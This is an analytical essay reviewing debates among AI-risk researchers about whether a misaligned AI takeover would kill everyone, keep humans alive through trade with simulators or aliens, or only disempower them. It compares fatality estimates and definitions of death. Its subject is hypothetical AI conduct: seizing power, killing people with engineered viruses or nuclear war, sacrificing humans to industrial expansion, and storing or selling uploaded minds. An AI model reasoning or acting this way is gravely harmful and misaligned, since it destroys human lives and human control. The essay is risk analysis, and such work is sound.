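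Soares finds another kind of sale more plausible. The AI would scan human brains before destroying them and keep the scans in case it ever meets aliens who will buy them. Kind aliens might then give us somewhere to live. Soares does not count this as trade between us and the AI, because we would have no part in the sale and would be relying on the aliens' compassion.

### What about a tiny share?

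In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt accepted most of this. He agreed that decision theory won't get us a large part of the universe, but denied that this settles whether an AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on the humans alive today. He complained that Soares sets out to answer that question but spends much of the post on whether we could get half the universe.

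Soares discusses a single star system near the end. He treats it as roughly one part in 2⁷⁵ of the reachable universe, so to refuse, the AI would have to be as sure that our choice didn't depend on its own as it would be that 75 coin tosses won't all come up heads. He thinks a superintelligence could be that sure if it spent a star's worth of resources studying us. It might not need to be that sure, because sparing humans could delay it by a month. By Ord's figures, that delay would lose it about one part in 60 billion of the universe, far more than a star, so it would need only about 36 coin tosses' worth of confidence.

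So Soares's argument still looks strong if humans are supposed to earn their survival by releasing the AI. It is weaker if someone else compensates the AI for sparing them, since a small amount of compensation is easier to provide. Christiano had suggested this in 2023, writing that humans would give up far more than a billionth of a universe to survive. For instance, they could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won and reward the ones that are kind.

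### Ten planets for sparing Earth

David Matolcsi worked out a version of this idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Suppose humans solve alignment and settle much of the universe. They then run many simulations of societies that are about to build a superintelligence, and let misaligned AIs take over inside them.

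To pass the test, an AI must leave the humans alone and change its own code so that it will never harm them, before it becomes smart enough to find out whether its world is real. The humans then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, while an AI that fails gets a server to run on at best. An AI that takes over our world can't tell whether it is being tested, so it has a reason to spare us too.

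Despite his title, Matolcsi says the proposal involves no trick, since people in lucky worlds are trading resources for Earth's survival in unlucky ones. He avoids the comparison between 1 and 0.51 because the people offering the trade own a universe that the AI never gave them, and they ask for one planet rather than half of everything. He also intends the simulation to leave the AI better off, so that the offer is not a threat.

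If humans win in a share q of the worlds that matter, an AI that values resources equally in all of them gains from a trade when q times what it receives is more than (1 − q) times what it gives up. If q is 10 percent, the AI has to receive more than nine times what it gives up, so ten planets for one is just enough. Matolcsi allows that the AI might lose a year rather than a planet, a loss he puts at no more than one part in 100 million of what it could reach. With q still at 10 percent, humans would have to give the AI about one part in 11 million of their resources, which he thinks enough people would gladly do.

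One commenter replied that an AI that has won could run far more simulations than humans could, in which AIs that kill everyone go on to prosper, and so reassure its earlier self. Soares thought that the number of simulations didn't matter for either side. In his view, an AI that cares about the world outside its own mind would consider how much humans can offer and in how many worlds, and it could do this without being simulated. Matolcsi agreed that this holds for an ideal reasoner, but he thought the first AI to take over might not be one, and that actually running simulations could help to persuade it.

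How much humans can offer in trade depends on the fraction of branches in which they win. Soares objected that this fraction could be much smaller than our estimate of humanity's chances. You might give humanity a 20 percent chance because you don't know how hard alignment is, but if it is too hard for people like us, we may lose in nearly all branches. If only one branch in 2⁷⁵ survived, the survivors could trade away everything they had and barely get one star for each of the others.

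Greenblatt and Matolcsi answered that this is hard to reconcile with working on AI safety. Tiny accidents decades ago determined who was born, so if one person's work changes our odds of survival by even one in 10 billion, chance must matter far more than Soares's figure suggests. Soares agreed that 50 years was long enough for chance to matter a lot, and said he had meant the figure as the point where survivors could no longer offer a star, not as an estimate of our chances. But survivors in branches that split off long ago would have many other doomed populations to save, and less reason to choose us.

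Greenblatt proposed a kind of insurance in which civilisations agree, before they know whether they will succeed at alignment, that those that succeed will use some of their resources to save those that fail. If three planets each have an independent 50 percent chance of failing, any one planet's chance of dying falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8, because all three would have to fail. Soares compared this to asking healthy people to share a cancer policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten. Soares also expected failures to be correlated, which seems the more serious problem, because if alignment is too hard for all three planets, none will be left to save the others.

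Wei Dai doubted that anyone today can bind the people who would have to keep Matolcsi's promise. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever gets rich. Matolcsi answered that if a child solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on toys, he would usually keep the promise as an adult.

Later, while the two were arranging a bet, Matolcsi persuaded Soares that the payers wouldn't have to guess what some distant AI wanted. They could wait until young aliens nearby were about to launch a misaligned AI, then make their offer to that AI. Soares said his earlier argument had been wrong, but he still thought the scheme amounted to the AI selling us to aliens.

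The exchange makes the proposal look stronger than Soares's 2022 post suggests, at least for an AI that reasons carefully and cares about what happens in other worlds. But Matolcsi admits that an AI might dismiss the idea of simulators it has never seen and kill us anyway.

### Cooperation without a deal

If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents that reason much as you do. Your decision to help with other agents' goals doesn't cause them to help with yours, but it is evidence that those who think like you are making the same decision. Each of them may therefore gain by giving a little weight to what the others want. This idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, requires no simulations and no particular partner. In 2023 Christiano wrote that it seemed enough to make an AI care "a tiny, tiny bit" about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares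 replied that the idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely, and that writing out his reasons was not a priority. The idea only helps us if the AI treats its own choices as evidence about distant strangers, and whatever weight it gave them would be spread over everything those strangers want.

### Who else is bidding?

Anyone who pays an AI to spare us has to compete with everyone who wants something else from it. Soares doubts that beings who might be simulating our world would care about us in particular, when they could pay for other things, such as gold obelisks. Matolcsi expects humans to be hard to outbid for Earth, because unlike most other bidders, they already have something here that they want to protect.

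But a buyer who wants humans might keep us in storage or a zoo rather than let us live freely on Earth. In 2023 Soares did not rule out an alien zoo, and one reader asked why the AI wouldn't run a zoo itself. The reader guessed that there are many kinds of aliens, so some may care about us even if most don't. A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that the same reasoning applies equally to aliens with frightening morals.

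In his last reply to Matolcsi, Soares said he expected any future we got this way to be strange rather than nice. Some aliens might buy us because they had agreed to, and he conceded that their share was not negligible, but others would do it on a whim and change us to suit their own tastes. Greenblatt noted that copying scanned minds takes almost no resources, so a kind buyer wouldn't have to outbid the rest. But the AI could still sell another copy to somebody worse.

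## Would an AI takeover kill everyone or only take power?

In a takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. Christiano doubts that pure indifference is the most likely reason people would die afterward. In his 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he ranked three other causes above it.

He thought the most likely cause of human deaths was war between AIs, in which even a few days' delay could be decisive. Weak AIs might also kill many people to win, either by carrying out threats meant to make humans back down or because they had no other way to stop humans from being a danger. An AI might also have preferences that conflict with our survival. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to delay its expansion, or dislike people.

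Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent. In separate estimates that year, he gave a 22 percent chance of a takeover and an 11 percent chance that most humans would die because of one, which is the same ratio. He asked readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next.

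Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, what Christiano saw as the leading cause of death mostly disappears. An AI that wins quickly has less need to kill people to win, so our survival would depend even more on whether it has any reason to spare us.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In September 2025, Greenblatt broke the question into parts in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He described the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He expected about half of the people now alive to die if AI took over, and he put the chance that a takeover would lead to extinction at about 25 percent.

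He agrees with Soares that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone. Like Christiano, he thinks the deaths would probably be a by-product of rapid industrial expansion. His estimate is lower than Soares's because he thinks the AIs would probably have a reason to keep humans alive.

He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to spare us, whether because they care about us or because outsiders would give them something in return. He also gives a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be impatient or unable to stop racing one another. They might also never get around to sparing us, just as human organisations are bad at pursuing aims that matter very little to them. That leaves a chance of 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70 percent, that the AIs have at least a slight motive and that it is enough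 for them to spare us.

Greenblatt then gives a 30 percent chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, enough to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it. Such a motive would overcome many of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15. He also allows that some AIs may not want to expand quickly. With both adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25 percent, then adds two other causes.

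| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die |
| AIs that want to kill people or do something as bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent.

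He doesn't show how he gets the 35 percent, but it fits his other numbers. Those numbers imply that, in cases without extinction, industrial expansion kills about 16 percent of people on average, the takeover about 21 percent and hostile AIs perhaps 3 percent. If these risks are independent, a person's chance of surviving all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64 percent.

The result depends mostly on the 85 percent chance that the AI has a slight motive to spare us. If that chance were 50 percent, industrial expansion alone would kill a large fraction of humanity more than half the time. One reader who considered the same reasons for sparing us put it at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would make mass death the most likely outcome.

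In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic. He put the chance that AIs would care enough on their own at about 35 percent. He gave trade a 75 percent chance, but only if the AIs take trade with distant strangers seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If care and trade were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84 percent, close to his original figure. But he agreed that they are correlated. For example, if humans wouldn't bother to rescue other humans, he would expect less from both AIs and distant trading partners.

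He also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, and the chance of effective extinction to about 25 percent. Replacing the table's 15 percent with 25 brings the total chance of extinction to about a third. These estimates are uncertain, even though he has worked on them more than anyone else. He had started from about a third in 2023, then said he thought extinction was notably less likely, before making these increases.

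Soares replied on Twitter, and Greenblatt copied the reply into the comments. Soares repeated his view that any weak preference about humans would probably become distorted. He also doubted that AIs would be more than 50 percent likely to sell copies of us to aliens, which seemed a rather specific outcome to him.

### Would killing people help an AI win?

Several readers thought Greenblatt had underestimated the deaths from the takeover itself. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once it had enough robots to manage without people, it could remove all these threats with an engineered virus.

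Greenblatt answered that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that their leaders often do best by avoiding bloodshed. Other readers pointed out that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, or at least foreign customers who won't impose sanctions, while an AI might need neither.

Greenblatt's other reply seems stronger. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, AIs gain control gradually. He argued that killing huge numbers of people early on would only have risked a stronger human response, and that by the end, killing them would have made almost no difference to the AIs' chances. He also asked how much it would help an AI to kill 90 percent of people rather than 30 percent. But he allowed that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass death.

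Another reader suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war and rebuild with whatever robots survived. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the reader conceded that his information about nuclear winter was probably out of date.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone?

John Clark Levin argued in 2026 that an AI takeover is unlikely to kill a large part of humanity but not all of it. If people learned that the AI was about to boil the oceans, they would fight back, and either they would defeat it early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. The AI would have to care about people just enough to leave survivors, but too little to prevent billions of others from dying as a by-product.

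Levin adds that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until there are too many patients, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies it would lose by sparing us. He says that when today's models defy humans, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona.

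He gives these estimates:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or a tiny remnant lives in something like a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1 and 99 percent of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1 percent die | 63% |

Levin says this means a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people in expectation. The chances in the table can't be conditional on a takeover, because they imply that only about a third of people die on average. They give 89 percent if takeovers are exactly the 37 percent of cases in which more than 1 percent of people die, and the middle outcome kills half of humanity on average. The calculation is then (29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 = 33/37.

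On that reading, Levin assumes that a takeover almost never leaves nearly everyone alive. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers that left nearly everyone alive, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall to 33/47, or about 70 percent.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks survival is much more likely. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he estimated that if AIs disempower humanity, the species has a more than 50 percent chance of surviving past 2100, and perhaps 80 percent or more. He argued that an AI doesn't need to kill everyone to take power, and that a few AIs with a weak preference for keeping some humans alive would be enough for the species to survive. They might do so to keep a promise they made during the takeover, or to run experiments on people. His estimate is compatible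 with billions of deaths, because it only concerns whether the species survives.

Levin's argument works well against a scenario in which half of humanity passively dies as the climate collapses. It is weaker against Greenblatt's total, which averages over many outcomes. A 50 percent chance that everyone dies and a 50 percent chance that nobody does would give the same expected deaths as that scenario. An AI could also kill many people, but not everyone, without being so finely balanced. For example, it might wreck human industry to prevent a rival, let billions starve, and then ignore the survivors.

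### Living without power

Disempowerment means that humans survive but have no real say over the future. Vladimir Nesov argued in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that this is the likely result if AI development continues on its current path. He guessed a 20 percent chance of extinction, a 2 percent chance that humanity would get a significant part of the reachable universe, and a 1 percent chance of a future warped against what people would want, which leaves about 77 percent for permanent disempowerment. These figures aren't conditional on a takeover.

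Nesov argues that the species now under threat are the ones that take effort to preserve, and that farm animals suffer because they are useful to people. A superintelligence would have no use for us, so it would have no reason to treat us like farm animals, and it could preserve us with very little effort. It would need only the slight goodwill that humans would probably feel towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Nesov thinks AIs might pick up this goodwill from human text.

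He also thinks our lives could be very good, since a superintelligence that had decided to keep us could easily provide excellent technology. But we would have only a small amount of matter and energy, which would limit how far our minds could grow and how long our civilisation could last.

One reader objected that this outcome was a fragile balance, because we would die out if AIs valued us slightly less, and they would share power if they valued us slightly more. But the range in between looks very wide. By Greenblatt's figures, an AI could preserve Earth using less than a billionth of its resources. It would have to be willing to give up at least 100 million times as much to give us a tenth of the universe.

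Another reader raised a more serious problem, suggesting that a superintelligence might destroy the biosphere to reach its immediate goals sooner, even if it placed a slight value on humanity's long-term survival. Nesov replied that an AI willing to give up very little for humanity could let it die out and restart it later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be humans at first. He acknowledged that this "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity".

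### What counts as death?

Greenblatt defines death broadly. He includes changing someone without their informed consent in a way that they would find as bad as dying, or that makes them an extremely different person. He also includes uploading people without their consent, unless they would be fine with it after thinking it over. By extinction he means that the takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years. He expects most of the deaths to come within a few years, though full extinction could take much longer.

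Soares counts it as death if an AI destroys people's bodies, even if something later revives them. He also doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces humanity with an optimised imitation. He accepts that "exotic afterlives" are possible, such as aliens restoring the dead, but doesn't think he has to mention them every time he says that people will die.

| What the AI does | Greenblatt | Soares |
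|---|---|---|
| Leaves people in their bodies, without power | Alive | Alive, but he thinks this is unlikely |
| Destroys people's bodies and runs uploads of them | Alive, if they consent or would be fine with it on reflection | Dead |
| Stores uploads and never runs them | Dead | Dead |
| Sells stored minds to aliens, who revive them | Alive, if they would be fine with it on reflection | Dead, with a possible afterlife |
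| Remakes people to suit its own tastes without their consent | Dead | Dead |

One commenter thought an AI would prefer to store us, because stored minds could be sold to more kinds of buyer. Some aliens might prefer a pristine frozen copy to living humans who had changed over millions of years. The commenter also imagined an AI that lets people choose between death, a basic life in their bodies and a far better life as an upload. Most would probably choose uploading, but it isn't clear that this would be real consent. Another reader guessed that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to an alien zoo.

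Greenblatt said that counting all uploads without informed consent as deaths wouldn't change his numbers much, because keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources and he expects an AI that wants to spare us to respect our wishes. But when he revised his estimates, he attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what counts as extinction. He also relies more on trade than on care as a reason for an AI to spare us, and an AI motivated by trade is the most likely to keep people as stored copies. The definition of extinction therefore seems to matter more than he suggests.

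The word "doom" is just as ambiguous. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online poll, about 80 percent of the 21 people who answered a question about how to define doom didn't count disempowerment. Two people who quote the same "probability of doom" may therefore disagree about whether anyone will survive.

### Is it misleading to say that everyone will die?

Shulman raised this problem with Soares in 2023. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Shulman argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. If humans will probably lose power but survive, he said, a warning of near-certain death is deceptive, even if it persuades people to take AI risk seriously. He compared it to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would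 soon kill everyone. He thought Soares should check the claim especially carefully because it was so persuasive.

Soares agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that humans would be stuck in the Solar System with primitive technology. But he thought that outcome was unlikely, and the futures he found plausible involved death in the plain sense. He added that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers. Shulman accepted this clarification and said that, in that case, he objected to the prediction itself.

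Soares gave Greenblatt a similar answer in 2025. He said a sale to aliens was "exotic enough and death-flavored enough" to leave out when explaining the basic danger, though he was happy to acknowledge that some people think it likely. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of dishonesty, since Soares believes what he says. But someone who hears only his warning won't learn that other researchers who also fear a takeover think many people could survive one.

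Both sides say the difference should hardly affect what people do about AI. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent, and wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation rather than merely survive. Greenblatt points out that a takeover would leave humans without power and probably make the future much worse even if nobody died. Soares thinks whether humans end up dead, in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

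The difference matters more to someone who mainly cares about the people alive today. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and that some measures could reduce those deaths even if AIs eventually took over.
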